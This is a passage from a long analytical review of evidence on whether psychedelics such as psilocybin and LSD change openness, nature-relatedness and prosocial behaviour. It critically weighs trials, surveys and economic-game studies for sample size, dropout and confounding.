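*Personality change in a trial of psilocybin therapy v. escitalopram treatment for depression* (Weiss et al., 2024) compared psilocybin with escitalopram, a common daily antidepressant. The 59 patients received either two full doses of psilocybin with daily placebo capsules, or two 1 mg doses of psilocybin, too low to have much effect, with daily escitalopram. Both groups had the same psychological support. After six weeks, openness had risen by similar amounts in both groups, and none of the differences in personality change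 between the treatments was significant.

The trial was too small to show that the two drugs affect personality equally. But openness rose about as much in patients who took a conventional antidepressant and had little or no psychedelic experience. A rise in openness among depressed patients may therefore not be specific to psychedelics.

### Two reviews with different conclusions

Two summaries of this research seem to contradict each other. *Who are you after psychedelics?* (Solaja, Haldane and colleagues, 2024) combined ten controlled studies with 304 participants and found no statistically significant effect on most outcomes. According to *Classic psychedelics linked to lasting increases in openness and drops in neuroticism* (Dolan, 2026), Vicentini and colleagues (2026) reviewed 48 studies and concluded that higher openness and lower neuroticism were the most consistent findings.

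The reviews cover different studies. Solaja and colleagues searched in July 2022 and included only controlled studies that tested people at least a week after the drug. Vicentini and colleagues looked at work published from January 2016 to early 2025. Of their 48 studies, 14 were experiments and 34 were observational, including online surveys of thousands of people who use psychedelics by choice.

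Observational studies often find that experienced users are unusually open. But they may have been that way before they took psychedelics, as with the students who were keen to take LSD in 1964. Rafael dos Santos, who helped lead the newer review, told Dolan that people high in openness or neuroticism may be more inclined to take psychedelics. More surveys of this kind make the association look more consistent but don't clarify its cause.

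Solaja and colleagues asked about thinking, creativity and emotional processing as well as personality, so only part of the evidence from the ten controlled studies of 304 people concerns openness. The significant results they found were that people became faster at recognising disgust and sadness in others.

Small studies will usually miss a real but small effect. If psilocybin raised openness by 0.2 standard deviations, a trial with 25 people in each group that compared only their final scores would get a significant result about one time in ten. Using their scores from before the drug as well would improve the odds to perhaps one in five. Most such trials would report no effect, so a reviewer who only counted significant results would think psilocybin had not changed openness, even though the direction of the changes might be mostly upward.

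So the two summaries are compatible with a small rise in openness, or with no rise and open people being more likely to take psychedelics. The controlled trials in the newer review don't settle which is true. Dolan reports that the psilocybin trials consistently found higher openness and lower neuroticism, which is hard to reconcile with the null results in healthy volunteers from Hopkins and King's. One controlled trial of ayahuasca found a rise in openness, and others found no significant change in personality. In the LSD trials, the lasting changes were lower neuroticism and higher extraversion and conscientiousness. Dos Santos himself said there are few controlled studies.

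### First-time users among Berlin students

Detecting a small effect requires a large sample, and people who take psychedelics outside trials can provide one. In *Personality changes following first-time psychedelic use in college students in Germany*, Volkmann, Seitz and colleagues (2026) used a survey that began in late 2016 among students at 17 universities in Berlin. The students answered questions about drugs and personality at the start and again a year later. In that year, 102 students took LSD, psilocybin or DMT for the first time, while 1,066 had still never taken any of them.

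This design avoids the main weakness of ordinary surveys, because the researchers knew how open the students had been before they took anything. Openness rose 0.20 standard deviations more in the first-time users than in the others. Adjusting for age, sex, income, psychiatric diagnosis and earlier drug use reduced the difference to 0.19, with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.38. After correction for testing five traits, the p-value was 0.16. The data are compatible both with no effect and with a rise of more than a third of a standard deviation.

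Conscientiousness fell by about as much as openness rose, with the same corrected p-value. The fall therefore deserves as much weight as the rise, although conscientiousness went up in the placebo-controlled trial.

The adjustment probably controlled for less than it seems to. As the paper describes them, the models allowed earlier drug use and the other background factors to affect a student's overall openness, but not how quickly it changed over the year. If heavier drug users were becoming more open anyway, that change would still show up as an effect of psychedelics. This may be why the estimate hardly changed after the adjustment.

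Other drug use may well confound this comparison. The typical first-time psychedelic user had tried three substances at the start and six a year later, while the typical student in the other group stayed at two. Many of the 102 first-time users had evidently started taking several new drugs, and perhaps meeting new people and going to new places.

To check this, the researchers compared them with students who had started using another illicit drug that year but had never taken a psychedelic. The difference in openness shrank to 0.08. If that figure were right, trying something new would explain over half of the apparent effect. But this comparison group had only 24 students, and the interval runs from −0.45 to 0.61, so the effect of psychedelics on openness could be anywhere from about half a standard deviation lower than that of other drugs to about half a standard deviation higher.

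The survey also didn't ask when in the year the students had taken the drug, how much they took or what the experience was like. A student could have become more open in the spring and, as a result, tried mushrooms in the summer. Another might have taken LSD a week before the second survey and still been in the afterglow when answering it.

These results are hard to compare with MacLean's because information about the students' experiences is missing. If a quarter of the students had a full mystical-type experience and gained 0.8 standard deviations, while the rest gained nothing, the average gain would be 0.2, very close to what Volkmann and colleagues found, but a small gain in every student would produce the same average.

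Only 15% of the 9,351 students who filled in the first survey also filled in the second. Students for whom psychedelics had been important may have been more likely to come back to a survey about drugs. The questionnaire also had just 15 items for five traits, with three for openness, so each student's score is rough.

The largest difference in the study was in neuroticism. Among students with a psychiatric diagnosis, it fell by about one standard deviation more in first-time users than the general pattern would predict. That result remained significant after correction, but it is based on about 20 first-time users, and Volkmann and colleagues treat it as a lead for future research. Regression to the mean could explain part of it, if students with a diagnosis tend to try psychedelics when they feel at their worst.

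Together, the trials and the Berlin data make a modest average rise in openness plausible, perhaps a fifth of a standard deviation or less. A rise as large and lasting as the one MacLean reported remains possible in people who have had a full mystical-type experience, but the evidence for it comes mainly from the two Hopkins trials and from a non-randomized comparison.

### What openness can say about values

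The questionnaire used at Hopkins divides openness into six parts: fantasy, aesthetics, feelings, actions, ideas and values. Despite its name, the values part measures how ready people are to question authority and re-examine the convictions they grew up with, not what they decide to care about afterwards. Someone with a high score might question a religious upbringing and conclude that only pleasure matters, or question a career in banking and go to work for a charity.

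On Schwartz's circle of values, this kind of openness is closest to self-direction and furthest from tradition and conformity. Most of the changes people describe after psychedelics are along the other axis, toward self-transcendence. More openness could go with more universalism, since someone who is curious about other ways of life may come to care about the people who live them. But the link would have to be very strong for the openness results so far to imply much change in universalism. With a correlation of 0.3, a rise of 0.19 standard deviations in openness would go with a rise of only about 0.06 standard deviations in universalism, far too small for any of these studies to detect.

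The same gap limits what the null results can show. A volunteer who stops worrying about money and spends more time with her parents has changed her priorities, but she may not have become more imaginative or more interested in abstract ideas, so her openness score could stay the same.

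## Nature-relatedness: surveys of people before and after psychedelic use

Many people say they feel closer to nature after taking a psychedelic, and this is more like a change in values than a rise in openness is. Psychologists call the feeling nature-relatedness. The full questionnaire that measures it has 21 statements, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Nisbet and Zelenski (2013) shortened it to six statements in *The NR-6*, and the studies that follow people over time mostly use this version.

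Respondents rate six statements about themselves: they keep in mind how their actions affect the environment, their bond with nature is part of their spirituality, it is part of who they are, they feel connected to all living things, they want to holiday somewhere wild and remote, and they notice wildlife wherever they go. The score is the average rating.

Most of these statements describe a feeling, an identity or a taste. The full questionnaire also covers attitudes to conservation, such as whether people may use natural resources however they like. Those items come closest to Schwartz's universalism, but people answer them inconsistently. *Is Nature Relatedness Associated with Better Mental and Physical Health?* reports their internal consistency as about 0.5, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. The short version leaves these items out, so a higher score on it means that someone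 feels closer to nature, but not necessarily that they give it a higher priority. Someone who has only become more spiritual could also score slightly higher.

Scores are stable over short periods. When Nisbet and Zelenski retested people after a month, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.83 to 0.84. Two groups of Canadian students averaged 3.00 and 3.34, and a group of managers 3.39. Agreeing with any of the six statements raises the score, so people who tend to agree with statements regardless of content score higher.

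### Three explanations for one correlation

Much of the evidence comes from surveying people only once. *Among psychedelic-experienced users, only past use of psilocybin reliably predicts nature relatedness* (Forstmann, Kettner and Sagioglou, 2023) pooled data from five samples. The oldest comes from an online survey of 1,487 American adults that two of the three researchers published in 2017. Participants answered questions about their past use of 30 drugs, their nature-relatedness and 17 everyday actions such as recycling and saving water.

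People with more experience of classic psychedelics felt more strongly that they were part of nature. One standard deviation more psychedelic use went with 0.30 standard deviations more of this feeling, after adjustment for other drug use, openness, conscientiousness and political conservatism. People with more psychedelic experience also enjoyed being outdoors more (standardised coefficient 0.26). The link with conservation attitudes was weaker (0.15) and not statistically significant.

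A correlation like this has at least three possible explanations. Suppose that psychedelic users average 3.8 on the scale and other people average 3.4.

- The users may have started at 3.4, like everyone else, and gained 0.4 from the drug.
- They may have been at 3.8 all along, with people who love nature being more likely to try psychedelics.
- A third trait may explain both. Say that adventurous people average 4.0 and cautious people 3.2, whatever drugs they take, and that three quarters of users are adventurous but only a quarter of non-users. The averages again come out at 3.8 and 3.4, although neither the drug nor the love of nature has influenced the other.

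Researchers can deal with the third explanation by comparing adventurous users with adventurous non-users, and in this example the difference would disappear. But they have to know which trait to measure and measure it well. The 2017 survey measured openness with two questions. When the researchers controlled for demographic details and attitudes to drugs, the coefficient for feeling part of nature fell from 0.30 to 0.23, and it fell to 0.21 when they added the remaining personality traits. So some of the association came from other differences between people, and unmeasured differences could account for more of it.

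The survey's mediation analysis doesn't show which way the causation runs either. Feeling part of nature statistically accounted for about four fifths of the link between psychedelic use and the green actions people reported. But the same correlations would appear if people who already feel part of nature recycle more and are also drawn to psychedelics.

The researchers thought it unlikely that nature-lovers are simply more drawn to psychedelics, because they saw no clear reason for that preference. Cannabis is also a plant, and its use did not predict nature-relatedness. The argument is reasonable, but psychedelics have been culturally linked to the environmental movement since the 1960s. The researchers also acknowledged that some users may see green behaviour as part of the same lifestyle and answer accordingly.

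### A survey that began before the drug

Kettner, Gandy and colleagues (2019), in *From Egoism to Ecoism*, surveyed people before and after they took a psychedelic. They advertised for participants on drug-related websites in 2017. Most of the 654 people who signed up planned to take the drug on their own initiative. Three quarters were men, the average age was 29, and only 62 had never taken a psychedelic.

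| Survey | People who answered | Average nature-relatedness |
|---|---|---|
| One week before | 654 | 4.01 |
| One day after | 379 | Not measured |
| Two weeks after | 315 | 4.13 |
| Four weeks after | 212 | 4.12 |
| Two years after | 64 | 4.38 |

The paper also gives the four-week average as 4.28 in its analysis of the two-year data. The lower figure fits better with its statement that scores did not change between two and four weeks.

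The rise at two weeks was statistically significant but small, at 0.12 points or about 0.14 standard deviations. Summed over the six statements, that is about 0.7 points, which on average is less than a one-step change in the answer to one statement.

Unlike the 2017 survey, this one compared people with their own earlier scores, so a lifelong love of nature can't explain the rise. But it had no comparison group, so anything else that happened in those weeks could have contributed. The researchers collected data from March to November, and for some participants summer would have begun between surveys. People may also have planned the experience for a holiday, or expected it to bring them closer to nature.

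The participants had also selected themselves. Even those who had never taken a psychedelic averaged 3.52 before their first experience, higher than the Canadian students and managers. People with more than 100 experiences averaged 4.45. Part of the association in one-off surveys therefore probably comes from differences that existed before anyone took a drug. Self-selection could also hide a real effect, because people who already score above 4 out of 5 have little room to rise.

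### How far dropout could inflate the gain

Half the participants had stopped answering the surveys by two weeks, and nine in ten had stopped by two years. If people who felt closer to nature were more willing to keep answering, average nature-relatedness among those who remained would rise even if psychedelics had no effect.

Hübner, Haijen and colleagues (2021), in *Turn on, Tune in, and Drop out*, looked at who left this survey before the four-week questionnaire. Younger, less conscientious and more extraverted people were more likely to leave. Enthusiasm for psychedelics at the start, a frightening or mystical-type experience, and improved well-being by two weeks made no significant difference. This is fairly reassuring, but they did not test whether changes in nature-relatedness predicted dropout or look at dropout at two years, and they could measure early improvement only in people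 who had stayed long enough to report it.

Nisbet and Zelenski's retest figures allow a rough estimate of how much dropout could matter. With a retest correlation of 0.84 and the spread of scores in Kettner's survey, a typical person's score would rise or fall by about half a point in a month without any drug. Suppose psychedelics had no effect, and scores rose by 0.5 for half of the 654 participants and fell by 0.5 for the other half. If 195 of the people whose scores rose answered at two weeks, but only 120 of those whose scores fell, the 315 who answered would show an average gain of 0.12, which is what Kettner and colleagues found.

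Dropout could explain the whole gain only if about 60% of the people whose nature-relatedness rose answered the follow-up survey, compared with about 37% of those whose nature-relatedness fell. That is a wide gap after only two weeks, and Hübner's results make it less likely. A gap half as wide (54% and 42%) would still account for half the gain.

The two-year result is much more vulnerable to dropout. Suppose that the gain of 0.12 was real and lasted, and that people also drifted up or down by half a point as before. If 15% of the risers (48 people) and 5% of the fallers (16 people) came back, the average gain among those 64 people would be 0.37, as in the survey. When so few people return, a difference of ten percentage points in return rates can triple the apparent gain.

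Kettner and colleagues mention this problem, and also suggest that feeling closer to nature may have led people to spend more time in it, which strengthened the feeling. Further drug use may also have contributed, since 47 of the 64 people had taken psychedelics again. The number of extra experiences had a correlation of only 0.06 with the change between four weeks and two years, but just 35 people had answered both surveys, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.4.

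### Ego-dissolution and natural surroundings

Ego-dissolution is a temporary loss of the sense of being a self separate from everything else. Someone who has felt the boundary between themselves and the world disappear might go on feeling part of nature. In Kettner's survey, people who reported more ego-dissolution the day after the drug gained more nature-relatedness. The link disappeared when the researchers added mystical-type experience to the model. Scores for the two experiences correlated at over 0.8, so the survey can't separate their effects.

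The researchers also looked at participants who had started at or below the average, since they had more room to change. Among them, ego-dissolution correlated with the gain at 0.20, so it accounted for about 4% of the variation in the gain. For those who had access to nature during the experience, the gain correlated more strongly, at 0.36, with how much they thought nature had influenced the experience. Judging by its p-value, that result comes from only about 55 people.

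The analysis used people's own ratings of nature's influence and did not compare people who were outdoors with people who weren't, so it doesn't show that taking psychedelics outdoors makes people feel closer to nature. Someone who had just begun to feel close to nature would naturally give a high rating. Natural surroundings also don't seem to be necessary. Kettner and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of eight placebo-controlled psilocybin studies in which 38% of volunteers later reported a lasting improvement in their relationship with the environment, although some had spent the session in a brain scanner. That figure is based on volunteers' reports of change, not on before-and-after scores.

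The people who feel the most ego-dissolution may have been about to change anyway, a problem that also applied to mystical-type experience in the Hopkins data on openness. Forstmann and colleagues also mention a study in which nature-relatedness rose slightly after four weeks of microdosing (taking doses too small to cause an obvious psychedelic experience). If the drug caused that rise, ego-dissolution can't be the only way psychedelics increase nature-relatedness. If expectation caused it, expectation could have contributed to Kettner's result too.

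### Seven patients with depression

*Increased nature relatedness and decreased authoritarian political views after psilocybin* (Lyons and Carhart-Harris, 2018) measured nature-relatedness in seven patients whose depression had not improved with other treatments. The patients took 10 mg of psilocybin and then 25 mg a week later, with psychological support, and knew what they were taking. Seven healthy people who received no treatment filled in the same questionnaires.

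| Average score | Before | One week after | 7–12 months after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nature-relatedness, patients | 3.67 | 4.14 | 4.12 |
| Nature-relatedness, healthy group | 4.02 | 4.02 | 4.05 |
| Authoritarian views, patients | 2.89 | 2.43 | 2.27 |
| Authoritarian views, healthy group | 2.40 | 2.31 | 2.33 |

The patients' gain in nature-relatedness was about four times as large as the gain in Kettner's survey, and it lasted until the last follow-up. The researchers used one-tailed tests, but the gain would also be statistically significant on a two-tailed test. The evidence for a fall in authoritarian views, measured with five questions, is weaker. The fall was barely significant at one week on a one-tailed test (p = 0.039), would not have been significant on a two-tailed test, and was not significant at the last follow-up.

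On both measures the patients started some way from the healthy group and ended up close to it. Recovery from depression could explain this, and also the rise in patients' openness. The healthy group shows that repeating the questionnaire doesn't raise scores by itself, but we still don't know how depressed people would have changed with the same preparation and care without psilocybin. Lyons and Carhart-Harris found no correlation between the changes in outlook and the improvement in depression, but seven people are too few to reveal one unless it is very strong. They also say it would be hasty to attribute the changes to psilocybin itself.

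### Separating the drugs, and testing knowledge

If psychedelics make people feel closer to nature by activating serotonin 2A receptors, both LSD and psilocybin should do so. Forstmann and colleagues tested this in 1,289 people who had used at least one psychedelic. Studying only users removes many of the differences between people who take psychedelics and people who don't. Once they had accounted for overlap in drug use, only psilocybin use predicted overall nature-relatedness, with a standardised coefficient of 0.18.

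They then looked at people who had used only one psychedelic. Among the 153 who had taken only psilocybin, those who had used it more often scored higher. Among the 96 who had taken only LSD, the association was weaker and not statistically significant. But the difference between the two slopes is about as large as its standard error, so this comparison does not show that the drugs differ.

If the difference is real, it is hard to explain by pharmacology alone, because Forstmann and colleagues cite a double-blind study in which people described similar effects from psilocybin and LSD. People may instead take the two drugs in different settings and with different expectations. Psilocybin mushrooms grow in fields and woods, and people may take them outdoors more often or think of them as a gift of nature. People who already like being outdoors may also prefer mushrooms to a synthetic drug,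 and comparing psychedelic users with one another does not remove this selection effect.

To get around people's tendency to give the answers they think fit a psychedelic user, Sagioglou and Forstmann (2022) tested what 641 people knew about climate change. People can't raise their score on such a test by wanting to seem green. Those with more psychedelic experience, mainly of psilocybin, knew more, after adjustment for age, education and other drug use. But psilocybin doesn't itself teach people about climate change, so any effect would have to come from people reading more about it afterwards. Participants took the survey only once, so the link may instead exist because well-informed people are more likely to try psilocybin.

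There is less evidence on behaviour, and it depends on what people say they do. Kettner and colleagues describe a survey of 150 psychedelic users in which 16% said they had moved to more environmentally minded work. A career change is a fairly definite event, as buying records was in the 1960s trial. But all 150 said they felt closer to nature, which suggests that the survey mostly reached people who had experienced that change. Comparing actual donations to an environmental charity between people given psilocybin and people given a placebo would provide better evidence.

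### Weighing the rise against the null results

A newer before-and-after study, *Connectedness as a candidate pathway linking psilocybin retreat experiences to sustained wellbeing* (Åkesson, Granqvist and colleagues, 2026), also had no control group. It studied 173 people at retreats in the Netherlands, more than half of whom had never taken a psychedelic. Those with stronger mystical-type experiences gained more in connectedness, a broader feeling that includes connection to oneself and to other people. Only 56 answered after a year, partly because the online survey platform closed. Dropout from the closure is less worrying than dropout from lost interest, because the closure had nothing to do with how much anyone had changed. But participants had paid about $2,600 each and spent four days in the countryside with a supportive group, and nobody knows how much of the change came from the retreat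 itself.

The 2026 results most relevant to values are less favourable. Kerr-Gaffney and colleagues found no lasting difference from placebo in social and planetary concern, and another study found no change in how important people considered environmental issues.

These null results are stronger evidence against a large effect than against a small one. If the King's trial, with about 30 people per group, had used the six-item questionnaire, it could at best have reliably detected a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. Kettner's gain at two weeks was about a third of that, and detecting it would take well over 200 people per group. A small, real rise in nature-relatedness is therefore plausible, at least for some weeks. But without a control group, we can't tell how much of Kettner's 0.12 points came from the drug, and the two-year figure adds little because so few people were left.

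The positive and negative findings are also about somewhat different things. A woman who felt at one with a forest on psilocybin may still feel part of nature months later, and agree more strongly that her relationship with nature is part of who she is. Her nature-relatedness score would then rise even if she still ranked environmental protection below her family and her work. In the 2017 survey, too, psychedelic use was more clearly linked to feeling part of nature than to attitudes to conserving it.

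## Prosociality: questionnaires, economic games and behaviour

Caring for other people is on the same side of Schwartz's circle as caring for nature, and researchers can test it by asking people to give something up. Psychologists define prosociality as concern for others together with a willingness to act for their benefit. Some studies of psychedelics ask participants how much kinder they have become, while others give them money or prizes to share. The results generally look better when participants have to give up less to give a kind answer.

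### Patients a year after LSD therapy

Some of the highest long-term ratings come from a Swiss trial. *LSD-assisted therapy in patients with anxiety* (Holze, Gasser and colleagues, 2024) reports a follow-up of patients who each had two sessions with 200 micrograms of LSD and two with placebo, along with talk therapy. A year after the trial ended, 35 patients returned questionnaires by post. Their last dose of LSD had been 68 weeks earlier if they took placebo first, or 94 weeks earlier if they took LSD first. On the Persisting Effects Questionnaire, their average rating for altruism and other positive social effects was more than 47% of the maximum.

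By then every patient had taken LSD and knew it, so there was no control group. The researchers also had not measured patients' expectations. Hopkins volunteers reported some increase in altruism even after methylphenidate or placebo, so part of the Swiss patients' 47% would probably have appeared without LSD.

The therapy may also have changed patients' social lives without changing what they cared about. A third of them no longer had significant anxiety at the follow-up, and their extraversion had risen. Someone who no longer dreads dinner parties will probably get on better with people and can honestly report a positive social effect, even if she cares no more about other people's welfare than before.

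The same patients completed a personality questionnaire before the trial and again at the follow-up. Their scores for agreeableness, the trait of being kind, trusting and cooperative, did not change significantly. With 33 people, the comparison could reliably detect only a shift of about half the typical spread in change scores or more, so it could have missed a modest gain. But the King's trial and Schmid and Liechti's study of LSD also found that people reported changes that did not show up in their before-and-after scores.

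Patients who had stronger mystical-type experiences reported more altruism (a correlation of 0.36). With so few patients, the true correlation could be anywhere from almost zero to about 0.6. People who tend to give high ratings will also score high on both questionnaires, which could inflate the correlation.

Some questionnaire results come from trials with a comparison group. *Psychedelic Therapy's Transdiagnostic Effects* describes a double-blind study of low and high doses of psilocybin that found positive changes in gratitude and forgiveness. But these are attitudes towards people who have helped or hurt us, so they are weak evidence of how we treat strangers.

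### Dividing money during the drug's effects

Economic games don't rely on people's own judgements of how much they have changed. *LSD Acutely Impairs Fear Recognition and Enhances Emotional Empathy and Sociality* (Dolder, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) used a sharing task in which participants make a series of choices about how much money they and another person will get. The options in one choice might range from 85 francs each to 100 for the participant and 50 for the other person. Choosing the even split costs the participant 15 francs and gives the other person 35 more.

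The researchers convert the average amounts into an angle. Someone who always splits evenly scores 45 degrees, and the angle gets smaller as people keep more for themselves. Four randomly chosen participants received the money they had earned, so a generous choice had a real but probably small cost.

Forty healthy adults did the task once on LSD (24 took 100 micrograms and 16 took 200) and once on placebo. They played six to eight hours after the dose, when the drug's effects had fallen to about half their peak. LSD made their choices more generous, but the effect was barely significant (p ≈ 0.045), and neither dose had a significant effect on its own. On LSD, they also reported feeling closer to others and more trusting. The trial was nominally double-blind, but participants rated the strength of the drug's effects at 88% to 97% of the maximum on LSD and about 1% on placebo. The result is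 reasonable evidence that people share a little more while LSD is still working, perhaps partly because they expect to, but nobody tested whether they still shared more the next week.

The ultimatum game instead measures how people respond to unfair offers. Suppose Anna has £20 and offers Ben £4, keeping £16. If Ben accepts, they get those amounts, and if he refuses, neither gets anything. Ben would make more money by accepting, but most people refuse offers this low, apparently because they would rather give up £4 than accept an unfair split.

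Gabay, Carhart-Harris and colleagues (2018), in *Psilocybin and MDMA reduce costly punishment in the Ultimatum Game*, had 19 men play the responder, who accepts or refuses a proposed split of money. Each man played once without a drug and once an hour after an injection of psilocybin, when most of its effects had worn off. After psilocybin, the odds that they would refuse an unfair offer (£2 or £4 out of £20) were 0.48 times as high as without the drug. For a man who normally refuses half of such offers, that would mean refusing about a third.

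Gabay and colleagues suggest that psilocybin made the men care more about how the other player fared. However, the men also received offers they knew a computer had generated at random. Refusing one of these hurt only the man himself, so concern for another player could not affect the decision. Psilocybin reduced refusals of these offers (odds ratio 0.30) at least as much as refusals of the other player's offers.

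A simpler explanation is that bad offers annoyed the men less. That would fit a small placebo-controlled study, described in *Psychedelic Therapy's Transdiagnostic Effects*, in which psilocybin made people feel less excluded during a staged social rejection. The men may also just have wanted the money, although they believed they would receive only 1% of what they earned, so refusing £4 would cost them 4p.

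The design leaves room for other explanations too. The men had all taken psychedelics before and knew they were getting psilocybin. They also always played without the drug first, so practice or boredom could have made them less willing to refuse offers. In a separate group of 15 people who played twice without drugs, choices were fairly consistent, which makes a large practice effect less likely. But choices were less consistent for the computer offers, where psilocybin seemed to have the most effect.

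The same paper reports a placebo-controlled study of MDMA (ecstasy), which is not a classic psychedelic but is known for making people feel close to others. Its results look more like concern for the other player. MDMA significantly reduced refusals of unfair offers from people but not from the computer. The men also offered more of the money themselves on MDMA (56%) than on placebo (48%).

Another placebo-controlled experiment, *Acute effects of MDMA on trust, cooperative behaviour and empathy*, found no such effect on offers or refusals. It also used the dictator game, in which one player alone decides how much money to give another. The 22 participants gave almost the same amount on MDMA (2.82 on average) as on placebo (2.77). Even MDMA, with its reputation for prosocial effects, produces inconsistent results in groups of about 20, so a single small study of LSD or psilocybin can't settle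 much.

### Empathy in the days after a dose

Researchers have followed people for somewhat longer with empathy tests. In the usual test, participants see 40 photographs of people in emotional situations and pick the word that best describes what each person is feeling. The number of correct answers is their score for cognitive empathy. They also rate from 1 to 9 how concerned they feel for the person and how strongly the picture affects them, and these ratings make up their score for emotional empathy.

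In Dolder's study, LSD raised emotional empathy (how much people felt for others), mainly for people who were happy, and lowered cognitive empathy (how accurately they read others). *Effect of Psilocybin on Empathy and Moral Decision-Making* (2017) reported that psilocybin also raised emotional empathy in 32 volunteers tested during the drug's effects, but had no effect on cognitive empathy. According to the review *Psychedelic Cognition*, psilocybin did not change the choices that 24 volunteers made in hypothetical moral dilemmas.

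*Sub-Acute Effects of Psilocybin on Empathy, Creative Thinking, and Subjective Well-Being* (Mason, Mischler and colleagues, 2019) examined whether the effect lasts. At retreats in the Netherlands, the researchers tested 55 people on the evening before they drank psilocybin truffle tea, 50 on the morning after and 22 a week later. The morning after, people felt more concern for people shown in photographs (by about 0.45 standard deviations) and were more strongly affected by them. After a week, the rise in concern had gone. People were still more affected than before by pictures of unhappy people, but that result was barely statistically significant.

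The study had no placebo group, and 60% of the participants missed the last test. Participants took the first two tests in a large country house with people who were sharing the experience, and the third online. People might well feel warmer towards strangers in photographs the morning after an intense day with a group, even if their tea had contained no psychedelic.

A placebo-controlled trial gives a better idea of how long the effect lasts. In *Psilocybin increases emotional empathy in patients with major depression*, patients given psilocybin felt more concern at two, eight and fourteen days for the people in the photographs than patients given placebo. The difference was largest on day eight, at 1.12 points or 0.66 standard deviations, although it could have been as small as 0.13 points. As with openness and nature-relatedness, relief from depression might explain the difference.

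The results with ayahuasca are less consistent. *The Psychedelic Future of Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Treatment* describes one placebo-controlled study in which people felt more for those in distress after a ceremony, and another in which emotional empathy rose only after a week.

In most of these studies, scores rise on the part of the test that has no right answers. People rate their own concern, and they can easily choose 7 instead of 6. Dolder and colleagues consider flattering answers less likely when people are asked how strongly a picture affects them, because that question doesn't mention concern. In the depression trial, psilocybin had no significant effect on answers to that question or on the number of emotions patients identified correctly.

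### Festivals and other gatherings

The largest behavioural study, *Prosocial correlates of transformative experiences at secular multi-day mass gatherings* (Yudkin, Prosser and colleagues, 2022), tested 1,215 people at festivals in Britain and the United States. One was Burning Man, a week-long gathering in the Nevada desert where people give things away instead of selling them. Assistants ran a booth with a sign inviting people to play games for science.

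Visitors played a version of the dictator game with ten tickets for prizes from a mystery box. They could keep the tickets or put some in an envelope for a stranger at the same event. On average they gave away 62%, compared with about 28% in ordinary dictator games. But ordinary games use money, whereas the prizes here were things like lollipops and earplugs. Generosity did not rise over the days of an event, and people who said the event had transformed them gave no more than others, at least while they were there.

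The researchers also measured how widely people's moral concern extended. Participants imagined having 14 free hours and named people at increasing social distances, from the person closest to them (1) to a remote acquaintance (100). They said how many hours they would spend doing each person a favour. One participant might offer 14 hours to a sister, six to a colleague and none to the acquaintance. Another might offer 14, ten and five. The second participant's hours fall more slowly with distance, so the area under the curve of hours against social distance is larger. The researchers treated a larger area as a wider circle of moral concern.

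This score was higher among people tested later in an event. Yudkin and colleagues attribute the rise partly to people feeling transformed and therefore more connected to humanity, but they estimate that this accounted for only about 3% of it. Most people at the booth played only once, so the rise may also reflect differences between those who played on the first day and those who played on the fifth.

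Six months later, 710 people answered an online survey, and about 400 of them played the ticket game for a chance to win a $50 voucher. The players gave away 65% of their tickets. They gave about 0.28 more tickets for each extra point on a seven-point scale of how transformative the event had been.

This is one of the few long-term findings based on something people actually gave up, but it has little to do with psychedelics and may not reflect any change. Nobody had played the ticket game before the event, so generous people may just be more inclined to call a festival transformative. Among the 62 people who played both at an event and in the weeks afterwards, the two results correlated at only 0.15, so a single round may be a poor measure of how generous someone usually is.

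Psychedelic users rated their experience 0.37 points more transformative than other visitors did, after adjustment for other drug use, mood and background. Their experiences stood out mainly for a changed view of reality and of themselves. Psychedelic use was most weakly linked to a feeling of connection to a community, culture or history, although social feelings were among the most common parts of the experience for visitors in general.

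A related paper, *Transformative experience and social connectedness mediate the mood-enhancing effects of psychedelic use* (Forstmann, Yudkin and colleagues, 2020), linked psychedelic use to better mood through feeling transformed and more connected. It was based on more than 1,200 people at six gatherings. In their main analyses of generosity, Yudkin and colleagues adjusted for drug use instead of comparing how many tickets users and non-users gave away, so the festival results don't show that psychedelics made anyone more generous.

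### Feeling connected and valuing other people

Much of the recent retreat research measures connectedness, but a rise in connectedness does not necessarily mean a rise in concern for others. For example, one statement on the scale that Åkesson and colleagues used at Dutch retreats is about feeling one's head connected to one's heart. The rise in people's scores went along with an increase in their own wellbeing, but the study did not examine whether anyone else was better off.

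Connectedness describes how someone's relationships feel to them, whereas benevolence and universalism concern how much other people's welfare matters to them when it competes with something else. Two people can therefore feel equally connected and treat others quite differently. After a retreat, a lonely man may feel for the first time in years that he belongs among other people, and his connectedness score will rise sharply, but he may be as reluctant as before to give up a Saturday to help a neighbour move house. A nurse who feels cut off from everyone may still give a tenth of her salary to charity.

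Feeling connected might still lead people to help more, and the festival data allow a rough test. Yudkin and colleagues showed people pairs of circles with more or less overlap and asked which pair best described them and the rest of humanity. Those who chose more overlap said they would spend more hours on hypothetical favours for distant people. But they did not give away significantly more of the tickets they could have kept, whether at the event, just after it or six months later. All three estimates pointed towards slightly more giving, so there may be a weak link between feeling connected and giving.

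The group may also explain more of the gain in connectedness than the drug does. *Naturally Derived Psilocybin for Therapeutic Use*, a review from 2026, summarises *Psychedelic Communitas*, which followed 886 people who took psychedelics in groups. Feelings of togetherness during the session depended mainly on emotional support and on how well people already got on with the group and its facilitators. Later benefits seemed to depend on the togetherness continuing, for example through sharing personal experiences with the group. Åkesson's participants also met as a group before and after the retreat, and the organisers encouraged them to stay in touch, so they had a chance to make new friends, which would make most people feel more connected.

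Dropout could also exaggerate the gain. In Åkesson's study, people who had weaker mystical-type experiences were more likely to be missing at three months, and their connectedness had risen least.

*Examining Psychedelic-Induced Changes in Social Functioning and Connectedness*, an online study of people who took psychedelics by choice, found that participants felt more connected afterwards and described themselves as less critical and quarrelsome. Cognitive empathy rose only in participants who had scored low at the start, a pattern that regression to the mean would produce even if the drug had no effect.

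### Costly help for strangers, months later

The table lists the main results by the time between the drug or event and testing. The last column shows what participants gave up by answering more kindly.

| Time of test | What people did | Result | Cost of a kinder answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour after psilocybin (Gabay and colleagues) | Accepted or refused unfair splits | Fewer refusals, even of a computer's offers | None: accepting paid more |
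| 6–8 hours after LSD (Dolder and colleagues) | Divided money with another person | Slightly more generous | Real money for a few people drawn at random |
| 1–7 days after psilocybin (Mason and colleagues) | Rated their concern for people in photographs | Higher next morning, back to normal after a week | None |
| 2–14 days after psilocybin (*Psilocybin increases emotional empathy in patients with major depression*) | Rated their concern for people in photographs | Higher than placebo throughout | None |
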